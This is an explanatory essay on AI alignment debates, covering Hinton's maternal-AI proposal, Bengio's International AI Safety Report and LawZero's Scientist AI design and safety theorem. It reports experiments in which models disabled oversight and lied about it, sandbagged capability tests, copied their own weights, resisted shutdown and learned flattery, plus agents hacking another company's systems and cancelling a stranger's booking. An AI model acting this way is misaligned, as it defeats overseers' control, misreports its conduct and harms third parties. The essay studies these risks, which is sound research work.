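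Evolved care is also a poor standard for a system that nobody can replace. Parents usually favour their own children over other people's, and some neglect or harm their own. Hinton's answer is that other AI "mothers" would restrain one that went wrong. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument about learning, because copies of a single model are identical and would share any flaw, whereas human mothers differ enough that one's failure is little evidence that another will fail. His answer would require different teams to train several superintelligent systems in different ways, and most of those systems to turn out well.

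Conflicting human values pose a similar problem for Hinton's proposal. He told TMTPost that asking AI to align with human values is like asking for a line parallel to two lines at right angles, because people disagree so deeply. An AI that cared for people as a mother does would face the same disagreements among eight billion people, who are often at war with each other.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs and is an old friend of Hinton's, objected to the idea of AI as a mother. "I think that's the wrong way to frame it," she told CNN the day after his talk. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. But Hinton argues that a superintelligence would not remain a tool. People don't need an AI mother if Li is right that it can, but she has not said what would protect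 their dignity if it can't.

But a caregiver need not keep people helpless. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that good caregivers support a child's growing independence without aiming at a fixed result. This is a better answer to Li than any Hinton has given. One difficulty, which the paper takes from the writer Brian Christian, is that caregivers often overrule what someone wants now for the sake of their long-term good. Parents can justify this partly because children grow up and can then judge how they were treated. People would never catch up with a superintelligence, so they might never be able to tell it that it had overruled them too often.

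Others propose a different relationship between people and AI. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, said at Ai4 that people should build collaborative relationships with AI rather than try to instil values in it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) reverses Hinton's analogy by making the AI the child. People would align it at first, then loosen their control as it matured and negotiate its goals with it. This looks riskier than Hinton's plan, because someone would have to judge that the upbringing had worked before giving up the means to correct the AI.

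Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he agreed with Hinton and called the proposal "a simplified version" of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn* describes LeCun's "objective-driven AI" as a system whose architecture permits only actions that serve objectives people have given it, within fixed guardrails. The two main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler ones, such as not running people over. LeCun compares these guardrails to animal instincts.

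The agreement is weaker than it sounds, because Hinton thinks submission will fail. LeCun's design does have the advantage that further training cannot weaken a rule built into the architecture. But someone has to write that rule, and while "Don't run people over" is fairly easy to specify, empathy is about as hard to define as the care Hinton wants. A very capable planner may also find harmful actions that satisfy the rule's wording. Bengio would avoid both designs by building AI that has no goals of its own.

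### A first test, with glasses of water

In November 2026 Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, published a direct attempt to build a version of Hinton's idea. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so in the experiment one network brings up another.

The main setting is a very small simulated world where people get thirsty and the child network has two steps to answer each request. At each step it can hand over water, swap the water for a fresh supply, or continue its own rewarded task. Sometimes the water is poisoned. While the mother network is present, it blocks harmful choices and trains the child to score every action from 0 to 1, with lower scores for actions that could lead to more harm. Once the mother network is gone, a veto allows only actions that score at least 0.5, or the highest-scoring action if none does. If the water is poisoned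 and two steps remain, continuing the task harms nobody immediately, but it scores only 0.2 because it leaves too little time to swap the water and then serve it. Swapping the water scores 1 and is the only action the veto allows.

Balogh shows that the form of the restriction matters. Suppose the network multiplied the value of a harmful action by 0.1. A harmful action worth 100 would then count as 10 and still beat a harmless one worth 5, so a large enough reward would always lead the network to choose harm. A veto blocks the harmful action however large the reward. In a combined test with water and speech, the protected networks used no harmful words in 270 speech episodes and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh also found some support for Hinton's claim that care and capability are separable.

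The result is encouraging on the narrow question of whether a learned standard can survive further learning and growing temptation. Balogh defined harm in advance, for a world with only 27 kinds of situation, and the guarantees hold only while the veto and the rule for updating the network stay protected. The design is therefore closer to LeCun's guardrails than to a mother who could stop caring and chooses not to. Balogh says there is no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism.

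Hinton may have become less sure that a machine's drive to protect people would last. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), relaying the news agency EFE, reports that he questioned whether the drive would last in systems that can change their own code. A year earlier he had told TMTPost that such a system wouldn't want to change it. He nevertheless kept promoting the idea of maternal AI through 2026. On 20 October, at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, he again argued for a mother rather than an obedient assistant, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). Three days later he proposed the mother and child again in the Gödel Lecture in Vienna. TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) announced his theme as "Is AI like us and will it like us?"

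## What did Bengio do as chair of the International AI Safety Report?

Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report since November 2023, a role that requires him to present other scientists' views as fairly as his own. The report summarises research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. It covers what these systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well the available safeguards work.

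### The commission from Bletchley Park

The project began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support it, as did the European Union. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio and provided a secretariat. Under the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), he could only summarise existing research and identify what needed more study, and could not recommend policies or regulations.

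Within those limits he had a great deal of power. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and content, including the wording. Each government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which discusses drafts at two or more meetings. The chair has to seek agreement among the members. If he can't get it, he decides, and members who still disagree can ask to have their objections recorded in a footnote or appendix. Governments have far more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

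Those rules formally covered only the first two publications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still gave the chair "ultimate responsibility", but said that he and the writers jointly had full discretion over the content and that the panel offered only technical feedback.

Many panel members are officials rather than researchers. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes Canada's chief science adviser and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Japan's nominee is a Sony executive. Outside reviewers also comment on the drafts. Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had kept companies out of the first publication to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them because they do so much of the research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and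 Microsoft reviewed the next edition, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 one. Hinton has been a senior adviser since the January 2025 edition.

### Describing choices without making them

The International AI Safety Report describes what governments could do and the possible drawbacks of each option, without recommending one. For example, the 2026 section on loss of control notes that keeping AI out of critical systems may sacrifice some of its benefits, and that letting it in may increase the risk if safeguards prove inadequate.

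*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) treated rules for developers in the same way. Some approaches require safeguards only once there is new evidence of a risk, while others require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Bengio had argued for something like the second approach in 2023, but the passage does not reveal this.

The interim report of May 2024 came closer to breaking the rule. Its conclusion cited the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a serious danger, as a reason to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, which is advice few governments would object to.

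### Five publications and a United Nations panel

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, which came out six months after the summit. Thirty countries, the EU and the United Nations had nominated panel members. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, called the project "the world's highest-stakes literature review". The experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The report cited an estimate that AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. It also concluded that no existing technique could give quantitative guarantees of safety.

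For the first full report, in January 2025, the number of experts rose to 96. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, also nominated someone to the panel. The International AI Safety Report estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year. If recent trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would need roughly 100 times as much as the largest of 2023. There was also new evidence from experiments in which an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at planning how to produce biological weapons. One company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from "low" to "medium".

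The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024. Within weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model at programming and at abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a signed note at the front of the report. In it he admitted that one of these results was a breakthrough he had thought out of reach until recently. He said progress might speed up, but there was not yet information to confirm or rule out major new risks. Footnotes to several key findings referred to his note.

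By the following autumn the team had decided that one report a year was too slow, according to the foreword to *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), and it began to publish shorter Key Updates. The October update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*) covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and again had a panel from 30 countries and the three international organisations. The November update covered safeguards. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice.

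More than 100 experts contributed to the second full report, published in February 2026, and 29 countries and the same three organisations nominated panel members. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In one competition, an agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The writers used evidence from before December 2025, and the half-hour figure was soon out of date.

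Bengio has since become co-chair, with the journalist Maria Ressa, of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts come from 37 countries and, according to Mila, serve in a personal capacity. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report has a wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists education, agriculture, human rights, culture and child safety among its subjects.

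### How the wording on loss of control changed

All three main editions have a section on loss of control. The table compares their definitions of it, their assessments of AI at the time, and their descriptions of expert opinion.

| Edition | Meaning of loss of control | AI at the time | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents | "No significant loss of control risk" | Some find it implausible, some likely, and some a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it is severe |
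| First full report, January 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | Broad consensus that it "lacks the capabilities" | The same three views about "the next several years", but "modest-likelihood" replaces "low-likelihood" |
| Second full report, February 2026 | As in 2025, but regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", but not at dangerous levels | Some find even human extinction plausible; others find such catastrophes implausible |

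The report's conclusion about existing AI barely changed, but its evidence did. The 2024 report relied heavily on theory, including mathematical models which suggested that many idealised agents would gather resources and resist interference. It noted that most of this work assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers can influence which goals a real system learns.

By 2026 the International AI Safety Report could cite many more experiments with real models. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored worse than usual on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. In one laboratory study, researchers presented some files as a model's own code and weights, and the model copied them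 to new servers. The report added that when models tried such things, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them.

These results are a reason for concern, but they address only some of the conditions for losing control of an AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity to do so, such as access to cloud computing. The experiments mostly test ability. They provide less evidence about tendency, because an instruction to succeed "at all costs" encourages bad behaviour, and little about opportunity, because the researchers built the test environments themselves.

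The change from "low" to "modest" is harder to interpret. Neither edition gives a number for the word it uses, and the writers reported only modest progress in the relevant abilities between the two. Still, other researchers have relied on the passage. In June 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda Bengio co-wrote, quoted it as a summary of expert opinion.

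The International AI Safety Report had firmer evidence on biological weapons, because companies had acted on their own test results. By February 2026, several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models could help a novice develop such a weapon. But according to the report, it was still difficult to judge how much the need for materials would hinder an attacker.

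### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do about these risks before the evidence is complete, which the 2025 International AI Safety Report called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may leave society unprepared or be unable to prevent the harm, especially if AI improves in a sudden leap. The 2026 report added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

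An early rule is justified if p × e × H is greater than its cost, where p is the probability of the harm without the rule, e is the chance that the rule would prevent it, and H is the size of the harm. People who fear a catastrophe emphasise H, which may be so large that even a small p justifies acting. Their opponents can reply that e is small too, since nobody can write a good rule for a danger that nobody understands. Waiting should raise e, unless the harm happens first. If p is 1 per cent and e is 10 per cent, the harm has to be more than 1,000 times the cost of the rule to justify it.

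Waiting may also give governments less clarity than they hope. Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. This made a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety than it had been a year earlier.

The International AI Safety Report describes one partial solution, which is to agree in advance what evidence will trigger which safeguard. Companies then need to adopt the safeguards only if signs of danger appear. The approach is sensible, but it depends on tests that can detect the danger in time, and those tests had become less reliable.

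Bengio had already urged decision-makers in 2023 to follow Szilard's example and take precautions early. The UN panel's version of the dilemma is closer to his view than the version in the Bletchley series. In the press release that Xinhua quotes, the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, but did not mention the opposite danger of governments acting too soon.

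### How governments received the report

A British minister and a minister from the country about to host the next AI summit each wrote a foreword for every main edition. The host countries were South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw argued in his foreword that safety for poorer countries also requires fair access to computing power and data. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, the UK government predicted that the January 2025 edition would become "an important resource for policymakers worldwide". China nominated a panel member for every edition, and China Daily quoted Bengio and the lead writer Stephen Clare in its coverage of the 2026 edition.

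This praise did not commit any government to anything. The series still depends on Britain for its secretariat. The UK government (2025) promised to run it until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and a year later its AI Security Institute was still running it with Mila.

The United States withdrew its support. Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official, had represented the country on the panel for the first two publications, and it still had a nominee in July 2025. The February 2026 edition lists no US nominee, and Bengio confirmed that the US had declined to back that edition. The loss is easy to miss because the edition refers throughout to "over 30 countries and international organisations", a count that includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

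The withdrawal probably did little damage to the science, because researchers at Harvard, Stanford and MIT helped write the report and the largest American AI companies reviewed the drafts. The political damage is more serious, because the countries at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of the evidence as a basis for cooperation, and the United States has more legal power over the leading developers than any other country.

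### Does Bengio tilt the report?

Bengio was not a neutral choice. He had signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction before Britain appointed him, and he continued to campaign while he was chair, including in a briefing to the UN Security Council. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the first two publications, came from Bengio's institute, Mila.

One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, called the interim report "excessively negative" in its appendix of differing views. Seoighe worried that readers might think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice. Perhaps in response, the next edition's key findings include a warning against fatalism about AI: "choices made by people determine its future".

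The report mostly differs from what Bengio wrote in his own name, which suggests that he didn't impose his opinions on it. In August 2023 he had written that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Nine months later the interim report described existing AI systems as "generally considered to be controllable" and left open whether more capable agents would be. It also included an argument that Bengio's critics might have made, that losing control of some AI systems need not be catastrophic, just as computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

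The contrast is clearest in early 2025. In January the *International AI Safety Report* listed three expert opinions on loss of control without choosing between them. In February Bengio and his co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which refers readers to the report for a survey of the risks. They then make the case for worrying about loss of control, arguing that if companies build the AI they are planning, "humanity's future as a whole could be in peril". Bengio gave a similar warning in July 2026, in a statement alongside the UN panel's report, when he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Five months earlier the safety report had concluded that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Both statements can be true, because Bengio was talking about more capable systems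 than those that existed, but they would give a minister very different impressions.

Bengio also included sceptics in the project. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. Narayanan was a senior adviser on the 2025 and 2026 editions, and Kapoor was a writer on both.

The criticism is more convincing about the choice of subjects. In 2026 the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks" from the most advanced AI and dropped its treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Loss of control went from one of thirteen sections on risk to one of eight, although the section became slightly shorter. Bengio explained the narrower scope by saying that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel would cover the broader concerns. These are fair points, but the previous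 edition had listed bias and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, and a government that read only the 2026 edition would learn less about them.

Bengio also has a small conflict of interest. He and his colleagues mention AI without agency as a possible remedy for loss of control, because it could act as an extra check on untrusted agents. Bengio's LawZero is building something very similar. The section includes many other remedies, and the list of contributors gives LawZero as one of Bengio's affiliations, but it would have been better to disclose the connection in a note beside the passage.

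### Does consensus hide the danger?

Another complaint is that a text is bound to be too mild when so many people and governments comment on it. The rules give some protection against this because the chair can publish even if panel members disagree. No government can block a finding, and the writers can report a disagreement without having to find wording that everyone accepts.

But a list of opinions can also mislead. A minister who reads that some experts find loss of control implausible and others find it likely can't tell how many experts hold each view or which group has the better arguments. For the 2026 edition, the team added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, but the section on loss of control still gives no probability.

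Delay is another reason to think the report understates the danger. While AI keeps improving, a summary of published research will usually describe weaker systems than companies already have, as happened with o3. The Key Updates shorten the delay but can't remove it. Companies have reasons to withhold important information, and governments classify much of the research on biological and chemical weapons.

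The two criticisms call for opposite remedies. If panel members could veto the text, Bengio would have less influence over it, but any government could insist on softening findings it disliked.

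## What is Bengio's LawZero building, and is its safety argument sound?

LawZero is a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. In July 2026 its researchers published a mathematical argument that such a system would be safe. The central proof is correct, but it rests on assumptions about neural networks that the researchers have not yet shown to be true.

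### From a blog post to a government project

Bengio first proposed AI without goals in his May 2023 post on AI scientists. The current design probably dates from about mid-2024, since he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that he'd had its main intuitions for almost two years. He and a group called Safe Artificial Intelligence For Humanity described the design in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed using this kind of AI to help scientists with research, check what AI agents are about to do, and help people build superintelligence more safely.

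LawZero opened in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, and many of its researchers have ties to the institute, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). LawZero put its founding budget at US$30 million, as The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports. Some accounts say $40 million, probably because US$30 million was worth about C$41 million at the time. By the time the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size, the total had passed US$35 million. LawZero's researchers have also thanked Schmidt Futures and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter, for their support.

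Governments became interested in early 2026. On 14 February Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Days later Ottawa gave LawZero a letter of intent. LawZero was planning for more than 200 staff but could not yet say how much money it wanted, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. On 16 September the two governments announced their contribution at a conference in Montreal. BetaKit described C$300 million as secured, but LawZero (2026) wrote "up to" C$300 million, so the final sum may be smaller. The money will pay for an office in Berlin and for computing in Canada from two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

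LawZero says it became a nonprofit to protect itself from market and government pressures. If the full sum arrives, two governments will have given it several times as much as all its donors had given by April. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, justified the money partly as an investment in "sovereign AI capacity", meaning AI that Canada controls. That aim is compatible with safety research, but a government that pays for national capacity may eventually ask for products.

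### Why Bengio thinks AI agents misbehave

Scientist AI is a response to Bengio's diagnosis of why AI agents misbehave. He set out this diagnosis in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on 11 September 2026, after agents under test at OpenAI had broken into another company's systems in July. He traced such behaviour to the two stages in which companies train their models, each of which can give a model goals that nobody chose.

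In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People wrote most of it while pursuing their own goals, so the patterns the model learns include those goals.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Companies use it to teach models to reason through problems with checkable answers, use software tools, and behave in ways that human raters approve of. Raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true, so a model can learn flattery without anyone asking for it. After training, the model no longer receives rewards but continues to behave as if it did.

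Both stages can also lead a model to resist being switched off, for much the same reasons Hinton gave when explaining the blackmail test. Bengio expects this behaviour to become more serious as models improve, because larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that score well.

He presents all this as hypotheses, which are hard to test separately because the leading models go through both stages. Lu and Bengio (2026) offer one clue in *AI Safety*, where they mention models that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. This did not help with the user's task, so they suggest that imitation of human drives could be the cause.

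Some failures also have a more ordinary cause, insecure software. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The man objected at once, but the agent could not restore the reservation. Better software would have refused the cancellation, while Bengio's laboratory is working on a model that would not attempt it.

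*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail.

### Separating claims from facts

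The first step, which LawZero calls contextualization, is to rewrite the training data so that it distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x is true". One example is a web page on which the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A language model learns to continue such text. Scientist AI would instead receive a true record that the society made this statement in 2025, and would have to estimate separately whether the Earth really accelerates upward.

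Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a claim, with its author, place and date. The system can still consider "x is true" as a hypothesis, and must do so whenever somebody has claimed x.

Bengio and his co-authors expect this to favour understanding over imitation. Suppose thousands of authors, writing in several languages, describe a compound as toxic. A system could explain each sentence separately by the habits of its author, but the single hypothesis that the compound is toxic explains nearly all of them. Training rewards compact explanations, so it should push the system to work out what is true.

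The argument is plausible, but it depends on contextualization, a step for which Bengio and colleagues list requirements but provide no finished algorithm. Mistakes in this step could be serious, because the mathematics treats every factual record as certain. If a fabricated laboratory reading entered the data as a direct measurement, no amount of contrary evidence would lower the system's confidence in it. Treating most sources as claims reduces that danger, but it leaves the system with few examples of plain facts outside mathematics and science from which to learn what "x is true" means. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say that experiments will have to show whether the distinction between facts and claims carries over to other subjects.

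### Estimating what is true

The Predictor is the part of Scientist AI that gives the probability that a statement is true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. Its target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a prior (an initial probability for every possible explanation) and updating it on all the evidence. The prior covers causal models of the world and gives shorter ones higher probability.

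A small example, with invented numbers, shows why the treatment of claims matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a new product is safe, and its maker announces that it is. The maker would say so with probability 0.95 if the product were safe and 0.90 if it were not. The posterior is then

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The announcement provides almost no evidence that the product is safe. If the product then passes an independent test that 90 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass, the same calculation raises the probability that it is safe from 0.51 to about 0.83. A model that had learned to imitate the maker's publicity would call the product safe in either case.

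No computer can work out the exact posterior over every possible explanation, so a neural network has to approximate it. Training lowers the loss, a score that reaches zero only when the network's answers match the posterior. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes sets of intermediate statements that may bear on the answer, like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several sets. People can read the statements and check the reasoning.

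Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, when those answers depend only on the evidence, the prior and the type of model, and not on the effects the answers will have.

### Training that ignores consequences

Wanting to forecast accurately can give a forecaster a motive to interfere with the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict a World Cup match correctly. One way is to predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly.

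LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer can count for or against the Predictor. Developers fix the data before training begins. When they choose between saved versions of the network, they have to pick the one that scores best on those data, even if another version's answers led to better results in use. They may record what happened after an answer, but only as ordinary observations for training a new Predictor.

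The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Under the 2025 proposal, it would make forecasts as if it did not exist or had no influence, so they would be wrong whenever people acted on them. The 2026 design treats the release of an answer as an event with its own effects. For example, announcing a 5 per cent chance of a bank failure might keep depositors calm and leave the true chance at 5 per cent, while announcing 90 per cent might start a run on the bank and make 90 per cent correct. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Choosing between them means influencing what happens, so LawZero assigns the choice to the Scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor. The Scaffold has to follow explicit rules that people can audit.

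The formal definition requires consequence-invariant training to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of future events that the prior treats as equally likely, such as heads and tails in coin tosses that have not happened yet. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where a published forecast influences the odds. A Predictor that treats up and down as mirror images cannot drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to drive it equally towards −5. But it could drive the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

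The authors acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which they do not analyse. The formal property therefore rules out less than LawZero's phrase "no stake in the outcomes" suggests. In practice, more of the protection comes from the informal rule never to reward consequences.

That rule may be hard to keep over several generations of a product. If users dislike one Predictor's answers and LawZero changes the next one to please them, the consequences of the first one's answers have influenced the design, even though each training run followed the rule.

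### How the guardrail decides

An honest Predictor would answer dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones, so a guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor's own estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the log-odds of these two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).

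Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of harm is 0.02 if the system releases the answer and 0.01 if it does not. The log-odds are −3.892 and −4.595, a difference of about 0.70. If the designers set the threshold at 0.5, the system withholds the answer and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

Log-odds mostly measure how many times more likely the harm becomes, as two more invented cases show.

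| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Difference in log-odds | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 | Withheld |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 0.69 | Withheld |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Released |

The rule is strict about rare disasters, which suits Bengio's purpose, but the last row shows that it can allow an answer that raises the risk by ten percentage points. Designers would probably need a different threshold for each kind of harm. They would also have to decide what to do when withholding an answer is dangerous, such as when a doctor needs one in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious choice and say that other cases need separate analysis.

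Small risks can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, every one would pass, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a 1 per cent chance of harm to about 36 per cent. The paper acknowledges this and suggests giving the system a total risk budget for all its answers, but leaves the details to later work.

The same check can supervise an AI agent that somebody else has built, by estimating how likely harm is if the agent carries out a proposed action. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch fixes the fault, interrupts an essential service or creates a new weakness, and the surrounding code would compare these chances with limits set in advance.

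### What the theorem proves

All this relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated harm in the right places would defeat its own guardrail. The main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training will produce one. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, guardrail included, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than the designers allow, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

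probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is defined over randomly initialised networks, before any training. These are grouped by similar loss, a measure of how far a network's answers are from the right ones overall. Some fraction of each group is dangerous, and R is the largest of these fractions. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a group. With invented numbers, if R is one in a trillion and C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion. The bound applies at every stage of training, so it also covers a half-trained Predictor.

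The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction of each group is at most C times what it was before, and therefore at most C × R. The average over all the groups cannot exceed that either. The proof is correct, but it would also hold for many badly designed systems, for which C × R might exceed 1 and so set no limit. The safety of Scientist AI therefore depends on whether C and R are actually small.

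#### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes coordination. In their example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot. For the chatbot to do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1 per cent of the networks in a group made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000.

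The independence assumption is doubtful, because a neural network applies what it has learned in one case to many others. If it had learned that friendly messages never hurt anyone, that one error could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. If one network in a hundred had learned this, the dangerous fraction would be about one in a hundred. The authors say that their number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not require independence. In an appendix, they accept that their argument for rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions where networks vary widely with little effect on the loss. The theorem cannot settle whether they do, which is the most important open question about Scientist AI.

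#### Does training make them more common?

The case for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is an advantage over reinforcement learning, where deceiving a rater can directly earn a reward. But such accidents can be systematic, because disasters are rare in any body of data and a network that always gives them a very low probability will make few visible mistakes. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that questions about harm make up at least a minimum share of training.

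Nobody can calculate either number in practice, as the authors acknowledge. R is especially hard to measure because untrained networks almost never predict well by chance, so researchers have nothing to sample. They could instead search for dangerous networks among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because they might have searched in the wrong places.

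A simpler result, which does not rely on the claim about C, is that with enough computing power the Predictor should approach the exact posterior, and its safety should approach that of a perfectly honest system. Bengio and his co-authors emphasized this in 2025 because experiments suggested that existing models became more prone to deception as companies trained them with more computing power. But the result does not cover a Predictor that is still some way from the ideal, as any real one will be. It also depends on the exact posterior being safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use, which needs checking, as the example of the ten answers shows.

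The theorem is most useful as a precise account of what would have to be true for Scientist AI to be safe. Few proposals for safe AI are specific enough for readers to see so clearly how they could fail. LawZero's publicity sometimes claims more than the theorem supports. *The Case for Scientist AI* states flatly that the training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem gives only a probability, and only under certain conditions. LawZero's July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, is more careful and says that the argument is not an absolute guarantee.

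### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor will behave as if it had hidden goals, not ordinary errors. It measures harm using the exact posterior, which reflects only what is in the data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, neither the posterior nor the Predictor will indicate the danger, and the Predictor will still count as safe under the theorem.

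The argument for rarity also applies only to harms that require many misjudgements or very large ones. Some of the worst harms may require neither. One accurate answer about how to make a pathogen could be enough, and preventing the harm would then depend on whether the guardrail judged that single question correctly.

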